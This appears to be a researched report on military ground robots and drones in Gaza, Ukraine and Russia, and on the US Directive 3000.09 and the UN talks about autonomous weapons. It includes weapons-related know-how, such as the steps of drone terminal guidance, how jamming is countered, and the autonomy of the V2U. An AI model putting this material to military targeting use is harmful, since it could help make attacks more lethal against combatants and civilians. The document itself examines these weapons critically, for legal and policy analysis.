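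Under these rules, the army has a fairly good case for blowing up a building when engineers have found wires in its stairwell. Its case is much weaker for sites that "needed to be exposed", because an army that wants an open strip of ground has the same reason to demolish every house on it, whatever the house contains. Israel denies committing war crimes and says that it targets Hamas, which it blames for civilian deaths because the group operates in populated areas. To test that defence for a given street, an outside investigator would need to know what the army believed was in each building before the explosion, and the army has not released such records.

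The army has since taken its search robots to Lebanon. In 2026 The Jerusalem Post reported that engineers had sent them into Hezbollah's tunnels at Bint Jbail, in the south. The army, which did not know how long diplomacy would let its troops stay, said the robots' photographs helped the engineers destroy the tunnels faster.

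## Ground robots and drones taking positions in Ukraine

Ukraine is short of soldiers, and its army has attacked several Russian positions using only ground robots and drones. Ukrainian officials have called such an attack the first in history at least three times since December 2024. The targets were mostly trenches and dugouts where, as with rooms, attackers cannot see who is inside and may be shot at the entrance. In every assault that has been publicly described in detail, people steered the machines by remote control.

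### Lyptsi, December 2024

On 20 December 2024, a sergeant who speaks for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard told national television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv, using only machines. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* quotes him as speaking of "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment". Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones* reports that the brigade dates the attack to the beginning of December.

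Ground vehicles cleared mines and fired machine guns while FPV drones attacked from the air. The attack destroyed Russian positions, and the surviving robots then drove back behind Ukrainian lines instead of holding the ground, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with soldiers, officials and manufacturers. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* says the attack was meant to break the Russian line to prepare for later advances, and that commanders also wanted to test the robots. The Counteroffensive's *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* reports that commanders initially expected the test to fail.

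CSIS found that operators drove the robots remotely. Almost all the evidence for the attack comes from the brigade. The Counteroffensive interviewed the unit's officers, and the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) cites the brigade's spokesman and uses the word "reportedly". The attack very probably took place, but there is no independent account of what it destroyed.

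### Two prisoners or seventeen

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its machines. The brigade published a video but did not give the exact date of the operation, The Kyiv Independent (2025) noted. FPV drones and ground robots loaded with anti-tank mines had blown up the Russian fortifications. When another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians saw the message through a drone's camera, and drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered the position only afterwards.

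The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports instead that a ground robot launched a rocket and broadcast the message "Surrender or die", and 17 Russians came out with their hands up. The newspaper may have merged two operations, or someone may have exaggerated the story. The figure of two prisoners is more likely, because it comes from the brigade's own early statement, and a brigade has no reason to report fewer prisoners than it took.

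The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, also told CNN that his men took the position "without a single shot being fired". Explosives had already destroyed the dugout, so this can be true only of gunfire. CNN also describes two prisoners and says a pilot miles from the front controlled the machines.

### The position Zelensky announced

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war". He said the Russians had surrendered and Ukraine had lost nobody. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* lists seven types of ground robot that he named, but he did not say where the operation took place or how large it was. A Ukrainian analyst told The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) that it was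 probably a small, secondary position.

The operation Zelensky described may not have been new. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* notes that he did not specify which one he meant. Ukrainian journalists tried to reconstruct it from open sources, and their version in razomua.media's *Russians surrendered to cardboard cutout with inscription* has the same wrecked dugout and cardboard sign as the brigade's story from July 2025. Zinkevych also called his operation "last summer" the first of its kind. He and Zelensky most likely mean the same event, since otherwise they could not both be right that it was the first.

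In his announcement, Zelensky called the machines unmanned, which means only that nobody was on board. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robots Capture Enemy Position Without Infantry* (2026), soon exaggerated this by stating that they had captured the position "autonomously".

He also said that ground robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months and that each mission had saved a life. The mission count is believable, but one life saved per mission is not, because most soldiers sent on a supply run come back. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) lists resupply, evacuating the wounded, and laying and clearing mines among the robots' main jobs, and predicts that they will remain more useful in support than in assaults. Most still need a constant link to an operator. An enemy can jam a radio link, and a fibre-optic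 cable limits the robot's range and can break.

The US Army has practised sending machines ahead of infantry rather than using them to replace it. In an exercise in Louisiana in April 2026, drones struck bunkers, machine-gun nests and jammers and laid smoke. Two ground vehicles packed with C4 then blew up the remaining mines and wire before riflemen moved in. According to News Anyway, the brigade used 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of C4, and its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, said this cost less than three artillery barrages. He called the breach "uncontested" by the time the riflemen arrived. The exercise shows the sequence can work, but a real enemy would try harder to jam the drones and destroy the vehicles on the way.

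### How terminal guidance raises the hit rate

AI has made the clearest difference in the last stretch of an attack drone's flight. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Soldiers call this function last-mile navigation, and engineers call it terminal guidance.

The Russians place jammers around valuable equipment, which block an ordinary FPV pilot's signal within 200 to 300 metres. Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and delays of two or three seconds make a moving vehicle hard to hit. If the pilot loses control at the edge of the jammed area, 300 metres from a truck, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour needs about 11 seconds to cover that distance. A truck driving at 30 kilometres per hour moves about 90 metres in that time.

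VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, deals with this as follows:

1. **Approach:** the pilot flies towards the target area by live video. If he meets jamming on the way, he can make the drone hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
2. **Lock:** he finds the target, checks it in an enlarged part of the picture and marks it, ideally before the drone comes within range of the local jammer.
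3. **Track and steer:** lock-on software takes over the steering and can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour.
4. **Impact:** the drone completes the attack even if the link fails. If the link holds, the pilot can make small corrections.

A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. One program tracks the target while another handles the difficult flying, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Pilots no longer have to fly the final approach by hand, so they can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day, according to CSIS.

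CSIS also reports that one or two drones now do a job that used to take eight or nine, which fits the reported improvement. At a success rate of 12 percent, a unit needs about eight drones on average for one hit, and at 75 percent it needs 1.3. But highly skilled pilots already succeeded 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so they gain much less than beginners do. The improvement is probably large, but its exact size is uncertain because the numbers come from interviews, partly with companies that sell the systems, and units may keep their guided drones for clearer targets.

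A "success" also means hitting within what operators call a reasonable radius of the target. That is accurate enough for a tank, but in a bedroom the same error could kill someone standing next to the target. A person indoors can also break the drone's lock by stepping behind a wall. The hit rate measures how often a drone reaches what the pilot marked, so a higher rate also makes a civilian more likely to be hit if the pilot marks one.

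CSIS says that target-recognition software now picks out targets at about one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres. The Ukrainian system ZIR distinguishes categories including infantry, civilian cars and tanks. But labelling someone "infantry" is a judgement about their status, and, as with Lanius, camera images are often not enough to determine that.

CSIS concluded that no system on the battlefield was fully autonomous and that humans still made the decisions to attack. ZIR, as CSIS describes it, comes close to an exception because it can be assigned to find and attack targets in a given zone without communication. CSIS does not report that it has done so in combat. Its maker is working towards full autonomy.

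### A Russian drone without a radio

That conclusion described the war up to about the end of 2024, although The Decoder still presented it as current when covering Zelensky's speech. A later CSIS report, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, April 2026), found that Russia had "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. The report describes it as a winged drone with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It carries an Nvidia computer and software trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

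V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have communicated with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have approved or stopped their attacks after launch. This is the best evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets, but it is not proof, since a drone without a radio could fly to fixed coordinates. However, the V2U also carries a powerful computer and recognition software, which would be odd for a drone that only did that.

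Bondar also cites a May 2025 incident in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets by themselves. This is weaker evidence than the missing modems, because V2Us probably still had modems at the time and an operator may have redirected the group. She reports that Russia kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

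Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, and Ukraine has reasons to publicise a Russian weapon that kills without supervision. CSIS's podcast *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* repeats the finding but features the same researcher, so it isn't independent confirmation. Even so, at least one system now probably covers everything from search to attack, contrary to the older view. If Bondar is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. However, it searches for targets outdoors, and a winged drone like this is unsuited to searching rooms. There is no comparable evidence of a machine that searches a building and chooses whom to attack there.

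### How to surrender to a machine

According to DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, the ban on attacking people who are out of the fight protects anyone who has expressed an intention to surrender. Under one legal test of surrender, a person must do something that clearly shows he has stopped fighting, the enemy must reasonably be able to notice it, and the person must then submit to his captors. The soldiers with the cardboard sign met all three conditions, but only because someone was watching the drone's video and could read the sign.

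Lieber Institute's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* explains that an offer to surrender has legal effect only if the other side can feasibly accept it in the circumstances. A drone cannot search or guard a prisoner, so Ukrainian operators use drones to lead surrendering soldiers to Ukrainian troops. The drone's movement shows the soldiers that the operators have accepted their surrender. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" hotline arranges some surrenders in advance and sends a drone as a guide. By August 2024, it had reportedly arranged more than 4,000 surrenders (DroneXL, 2024), though this is not a count of surrenders to drones.

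Ground robots can make surrender safer for the captors. In January 2026, the Ukrainian company DevDroid released a video of three Russians who approached its machine-gun robot one at a time, took off their gear and lay down. In Charter97 (2026), DevDroid developer Fedorishin explains that a man who pretends to surrender may set off a grenade, but if a robot is taking him captive, the worst result is a destroyed "piece of metal". Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes the same model as remotely operated.

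In another case, Russians near Huliaipole surrendered after hearing a machine gun, unaware that it was mounted on a robot, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026). Raising their hands worked because the robot's operator could recognise the gesture, but they would presumably have done the same in front of a machine with no operator.

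Terminal guidance already creates a short period in which a soldier may be unable to surrender. If he raises his hands after the pilot has locked on and lost the link, nobody can call off the drone. Russia's Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone, follows a marked object without classifying it, so its software does not distinguish a soldier holding a rifle from one with his hands up. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025.

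An unsupervised machine would need to do much more than recognise raised hands. Russians in these cases surrendered by writing on cardboard and by taking off their gear and lying down, but a man lying down may also be taking aim. The machine would have to keep treating a soldier as surrendered after he lowered his hands to climb out of a trench, and distinguish him from a comrade who was still shooting. It would also have to signal that it had recognised his surrender, or he might run and the machine could classify that as an attempt to escape or rejoin the fight. Human soldiers get this wrong too, as the deaths of the hostages in Shejaiya showed, but they can shout a question and wait for the answer. Bondar describes nothing in the V2U that could recognise a surrender.

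### Humanoids on trial

RAND points out that soldiers can climb, jump and wade across ground that stops robots with wheels or tracks. Foundation Future Industries, the American start-up behind the humanoid robots in the CBN report, wants to solve this problem by giving robots a human shape. Its co-founder Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine, argues that the military's vehicles, weapons and tools are all built for the human body, so a humanoid robot could use them without modification. The same argument applies indoors, where stairs and door handles are designed for people.

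Foundation's robots are being tested in Ukraine, mainly for reconnaissance and carrying supplies, according to the Portuguese news site 24noticias, which relays a report in Time. The site says the robots can work in confined spaces and handle pistols and assault rifles, and that their heat signature resembles a person's, which may confuse enemy sensors. That could draw fire away from soldiers, but it could also make enemy drones more likely to attack any warm human shape, including a civilian.

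Neither report describes a humanoid clearing a room, or even opening a door under fire. LeBlanc told CBN that hands will have to be one of the biggest hardware innovations in humanoid robotics. This is a serious gap in the case for using humanoids indoors, because tracked and four-legged robots can already climb stairs, and a humanoid's main advantage over them would be its ability to turn a handle or move a wardrobe. The company trains its robots partly on videos of people doing such tasks. LeBlanc also argues that robots would reduce war crimes caused by the stress of combat, but the trials reported so far cannot test that because they mostly involve scouting and carrying supplies.

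## US Directive 3000.09 and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically bans weapons that choose their own targets, as Russia's V2U probably does, and US policy does not ban them either. The Pentagon governs its autonomous weapons through an internal policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. Governments have discussed international rules in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft an instrument, which may or may not be binding.

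### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public version dates from January 2023. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme, quotes an official who called that revision "a clarification, not a major change".

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system is close to the ICRC's, and both include weapons that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets and steer itself to one, as long as the operator chooses which.

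Designers of either kind of weapon must let its users exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has not changed since 2012 and that US diplomats have made it central to their position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 version of the directive still does not define "appropriate levels". US officials call the term flexible. In their view, a person can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand.

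On that reading, an officer who sends a drone into a particular house has already exercised some judgement, even though the drone then chooses whom to attack. That reading makes sense for a warship's missile defences, which must fire faster than a person can react and mostly face objects that are unmistakably weapons. It is much less convincing for a house, because the officer decides before anyone knows who is inside. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for keeping the ambiguity.

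Directive 3000.09 is more concrete about testing. The Pentagon must verify a weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further instructions from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link in a stairwell cannot send that request, so it would have to break off. If the software changes, for example through machine learning, the weapon needs testing again.

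These tests are meant to make "unintended engagements" rare. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 definition, which covers harm to people or objects that operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Possible causes include jamming, decoys and unexpected situations. The definition seems to leave out cases where the operator misidentifies a target, which could easily happen indoors. For example, if an operator mistakes a tenant's crutch for a rifle and selects him, a drone that then hits him has hit the person the operator intended to target.

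Some weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the legal review.

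Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons** that have no mode in which they are designed to work autonomously.
- **Supervised defences** that protect bases, or vehicles and ships with operators on board, from sudden or massed attack, if they fire only at objects such as missiles.
- **Supervised weapons that protect unmanned vehicles**, again only from objects.
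- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons** used against objects, such as jammers.

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides by hand, or mines. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, adds that the directive binds only the Pentagon, not the CIA or the police.

### Three versions of one drone

Suppose a company offers the Pentagon three versions of the same small indoor drone.

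| What the drone does | Category in the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Maps the house and sends back video | Unarmed, so outside the directive | No |
| Attacks a person the operator has selected | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Attacks any armed person it finds | Autonomous weapon | Yes, before development and before fielding |

An unarmed mapping drone falls outside the directive, however well it navigates by itself. If soldiers tape an explosive charge to it, it becomes an armed system and the exclusion no longer applies. US troops in Iraq reportedly did something similar with a surveillance robot. The directive's review takes place before development and fielding, so it is poorly suited to catching weapons that soldiers quickly put together themselves.

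A drone that attacks a person selected by an operator is semi-autonomous, even if it flies the last few metres on its own. It is exempt from the review only if it has no autonomous mode. A drone that loses its link at the window and then attacks the next human shape it detects has such a mode, so it would need the review. The 2012 version of the directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets after they lost communications.

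The difference between the second and third versions may be only a software setting. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Under the stricter reading of the rule, a company that builds the setting into the drone has designed an autonomous mode, and senior officials should review it. The article suggests that the Pentagon does not always read the rule that way.

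A drone that attacks any armed person needs senior review under Directive 3000.09 because it selects human targets by itself and no exemption covers it. Adding a supervisor who can stop it would not change this, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only attacks on objects. The officials could still approve the drone, but they would have to consider that carrying a weapon does not by itself make someone a lawful target. They would also need to know how often the drone mistakes unarmed people for armed ones in real rooms, and no maker of an indoor attack drone has published that figure.

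### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the directive's requirements.

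DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the speed of the revision. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if the revision shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. He wrote mainly about the danger to US troops, allies and partners.

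CSIS argues for treating the whole chain of machines and software that finds and attacks a target as one weapon system. In a house, one unarmed drone might map the rooms, a program on a tablet might mark a figure as hostile, and a second drone might attack whatever the program marks. A reviewer who looked at each part separately could classify the first drone as an unarmed platform and miss that the three parts together select and attack a person. This is a good argument for changing the definitions. Just Security also wants them tightened but sees no need for a wholesale overhaul.

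### Anthropic's refusal

On 9 January 2026, before Trump ordered the rewrite, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance within the United States. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's response to the refusal in February and March coercive and unprecedented.

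Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that the law and the government should decide what the armed forces may do, and that a contractor should not be able to veto a lawful operation. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By April, courts had issued conflicting preliminary rulings, and the underlying dispute remained unresolved.

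Anthropic probably knows better than a general how its models fail, so its warning should be taken seriously. But a limit in one company's contract does not apply when the Pentagon buys from another company. The Pentagon's position would be stronger if the law were clear. No specific rule forbids fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" could include them wherever a commander is satisfied that the general law of war allows the attack. A Senate committee has approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, but its vote does not make them law.

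### The two tiers and the Geneva text

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule. In 2023 they told an expert group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that the group's chair, from the Netherlands, led this work using a draft that the group revised from session to session.

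Many governments and organisations favour a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and allow the rest under conditions. Everyone can agree to prohibit a weapon that soldiers cannot use lawfully, because using it is already illegal. The argument is over whether the prohibition should go further and cover, for example, every autonomous weapon that targets people.

The group also argued about which machines to include. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in September 2025 over the word "identify". The draft covered systems that could "select and engage" a target without human intervention. By December, the wording in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was "identify, select, and engage". The extra word could create a loophole, because the maker of a drone that explodes whenever its sensor picks up a warm shape might claim that the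 drone never identifies anybody.

The chair tried to clarify some points on the group's last day. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves. If software chooses targets from a category, the system still counts as autonomous.

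A soldier who marks three gunmen on a video and sends a drone after them has picked a specific group, while one who tells the drone to attack armed people in the house has given it a category. The chair's test could also cover the second version of the indoor drone if the drone's software contained an unused autonomous mode. Classification under the directive depends on what designers intended the weapon to do, which gives designers more room to call the drone semi-autonomous.

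The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September 2026. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* stresses that the report is not binding. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that people must exercise control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes that narrowed the report's scope from all international law to the law of war and removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

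With the reliability requirement cut from the text, buyers of drones for use inside houses have less reason to demand error rates from manufacturers. The narrower scope matters if police acquire a drone developed for the army, because human rights law sets a much stricter standard for killing. The directive still requires reliability tests, so US weapons face a more specific rule at home than the one US diplomats accepted in Geneva.

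### Who wants a treaty, and why

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC was willing to negotiate on the basis of the July draft but wanted two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target description represents a person. The second, which earlier drafts had contained, would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon programmed to attack the bus could strike after the bus had regained its protection, which is far less likely to happen with a tank.

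It fears that weapons built to target people would attack the wounded and those who surrender, and that they would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. It warned that without these additions the text might merely restate existing law. Türkiye was content with a restatement, and told the group that the duties in the text should reflect only what each state had already accepted. It also said it opposed using the work as a basis for a treaty.

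Austria wants a treaty because the technology is developing quickly and because it expects governments to interpret the existing rules differently. It told a preparatory meeting in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil, Austria and five other states later proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument.

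Four military powers have resisted for overlapping reasons:

- **The United States** argues that existing law is sufficient and prefers national guidelines. It sought flexibility in how the text deals with human judgement. Some American military leaders have also said the country may have to build such weapons if its rivals do.
- **Russia** said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts the need for human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes.
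- **India** voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It considered a binding treaty premature and wanted the work to stay in the Geneva group.
- **Israel** has argued in earlier talks that the law of war already covers these weapons and that autonomy could make some attacks more precise.

Russia and Israel could be right that a machine will sometimes be more careful than a frightened soldier, because a drone has no life to protect by shooting first. But its makers would have to show that it can recognise surrender and distinguish gunmen from residents, and there is no public evidence of this for any indoor drone. Until there is, the possible benefit is a good reason for research but a poor reason to reject limits.

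### The November compromise

The Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group received a mandate to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered treaty negotiations.

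Many states support a treaty, but the published counts measure different things. In September, 76 states backed negotiations on binding rules, and 70 of them were parties to the convention. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 states supported a treaty in November and names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. In an October vote in a General Assembly committee, 163 states backed a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate "an instrument", so some of them may want one that is not binding.

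Accounts of the last night put most of the blame on Russia. In *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 relays a report from The Guardian that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The article is less clear about Europe, saying European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, but also listing Britain, France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law.

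It also says that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, which is generally fair but overlooks a 2003 protocol on unexploded munitions. Governments that wanted to ban cluster munitions gave up on the convention and agreed on a separate treaty in 2008. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same without Russia's consent, but the treaty would not bind Russia unless it joined. The United States, Russia, India and Israel all stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty.

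### Four limits applied to one house

In its 2023 report, the expert group said that states should limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can engage and how long, where and at what scale it operates, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. A house seems well suited to such limits, because its walls mark the boundary and a small drone cannot fly for long.

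| Limit | Possible setting for one house | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Armed people | A resident may be armed, and a fighter may be surrendering |
| Place | Inside the outer walls | Position errors and blast can reach the flat next door |
| Duration | Seven minutes of flight | A landed drone can wait much longer, and people come and go |
| Scale | One drone with one charge | The one attack may kill a resident |

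The ICRC's proposed limit on target type would rule out an autonomous attack on a house, regardless of the other three limits. It would allow such attacks only on objects that are military objectives by nature, and a house becomes one only through its use. The ICRC's separate proposed ban on targeting people would protect everyone inside from autonomous attack, including the gunmen. A drone could then attack very little without an operator, perhaps a rocket launcher parked in a garage.

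The argument for allowing more autonomy in a house is that a house is small enough for soldiers to surround it, call out the occupants and watch the exits. They can also enter the building's outline into the drone's software, as Nova 2's users could. A single charge limits how many people the drone can kill. A weapon that roams over 40 kilometres of countryside for an hour may meet far more people whom its operator knows nothing about.

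The counterargument is that homes contain civilians and radio often fails inside them, so the operator may be unable to stop the drone when a child comes out of a cupboard. A short mission also leaves little time to notice a mistake. Calling on people to come out helps, but some cannot walk, do not hear the call or are too afraid to leave.

Operating inside a building does not make the drone's recognition software more accurate. Suppose the software mistakes 5 percent of unarmed people for armed ones, and a house contains four residents and no gunman. If the errors are independent, there is about a 19 percent chance that the drone mistakes at least one resident for a gunman and attacks, while staying within all four limits. An army that sent drones into 100 such houses could expect about 19 of these attacks.

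Limits on place, time and scale cap the damage from each mistake but do much less to prevent mistakes. The case for a bounded space is strongest in a bunker or trench where soldiers already have good evidence that everyone inside is an enemy fighter, and that evidence matters more than the walls. Even there, someone may be wounded or trying to surrender.

### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". This duty also applies to drones bought abroad. A government that wants an indoor attack drone can ask the manufacturer for unpublished error rates and refuse to buy the drone without them.

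The words "some or all" allow a qualified answer. Lawyers might conclude that the third version of the drone is lawful against a bunker full of soldiers but unlawful in an occupied block of flats. Soldiers would then have to know and follow that restriction. A software update could also make the review outdated, because a new detector may flag different people even if the rest of the drone is unchanged.

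The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review. Türkiye, also not a party, insisted in Geneva that each state should conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Article 36 of the protocol does not require governments to publish the results, and no international body checks them. A review can stop a bad weapon if the lawyers are competent and their superiors listen, but outsiders can seldom tell whether one has.

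### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Nobody can prosecute an autonomous drone for killing a tenant after misidentifying a broom as a rifle. An earlier chair's summary of the Geneva talks, in Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work*, proposed as common ground that the law of war imposes duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not machines". Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed a line in a later draft saying that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines, but neither principle establishes which person is responsible.

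The state that uses the drone answers for what its armed forces do, and may owe compensation if the attack was unlawful. Criminal guilt is harder to establish because it depends on what each person knew and intended:

- **The operator** could be guilty of a war crime if he launched the drone knowing that it would attack civilians. If he followed his training and believed only gunmen were inside, he probably would not be.
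- **The commander** is responsible for his own orders. He can also be guilty if he knew or should have known that his subordinates were committing crimes and did nothing. That rule concerns subordinates, so it does not fit a machine very well.
- **The manufacturer's engineers** might be liable if they hid a known fault, but they work far from the attack and may never have known where the army would use the drone.

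A tenant could be killed even if everyone involved acted reasonably. Supporters of new rules call this an accountability gap. A March 2026 Reuters report, carried by ThePrint, cites the chair of the expert group on this concern. Opponents can answer that honest mistakes by soldiers often end the same way. The Israeli army concluded that its soldiers should not have shot the three hostages in Shejaiya, but it found no malice.

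The objection is fair, but investigators could ask those soldiers what they saw and why they fired, which they can't do with a drone. A drone that explodes also destroys any data stored on board. Investigators would need the video it transmitted, its software version and a record of how it classified the broom. A rule on traceability could require armies to keep that evidence, but the adopted Geneva text no longer contains one.

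## How much the human operator controls in each case

Whether an operator deserves blame for a wrongful killing depends partly on what he could see and whether he could still have stopped the attack. Both have varied widely among the machines armies and police have used since 2001.

| Machine | Who navigated | Who identified people or objects | Who decided on force | What the operator could see | Could he call off an attack? | Evidence |
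|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inuktun robots, New York, 2001 | Operator | Rescue crew | No weapon | Live video, often blocked | No weapon | Strong: tapes and records |
| SWORDS, Iraq, 2007 | Operator | Operator | Operator | Live video | Yes, until he fired | Good on design; almost certainly never fired |
| Police robot, Dallas, 2016 | Operator | Police | Police chief | Robot's camera | Yes, until detonation | Strong, but some records withheld |
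| CERBERUS robots, DARPA final, 2021 | Mostly software | Software, then supervisor | No weapon | Images and maps, when in range | No weapon | Strong: DARPA kept score |
| Lanius, 2022 | Software or operator | Software, then operator | Operator, according to Elbit | Live video | Yes, while the link held | Weak: mostly advertising |
| Nova 2, about 2023 | Software | Software found people, soldier judged them | No weapon | Live video and map, when in range | No weapon | Weak: mostly the maker's claims |
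| Search quadcopters, Gaza, from 2023 | Mostly operators | Operators, with some software | Mostly no weapon | Live video, when in range | Mostly no weapon | Fair: officials and reporters, no error rates |
| Explosive M113s, Gaza, 2024–25 | Operator | Unclear, perhaps nobody | Army personnel | Not reported | Yes, until detonation | Strong on their use, none on who was inside |
| Guided FPV drones, Ukraine, 2024 | Pilot, then software | Pilot | Pilot | Live video until the link failed | Only while the link held | Fair: interviews, some with makers |
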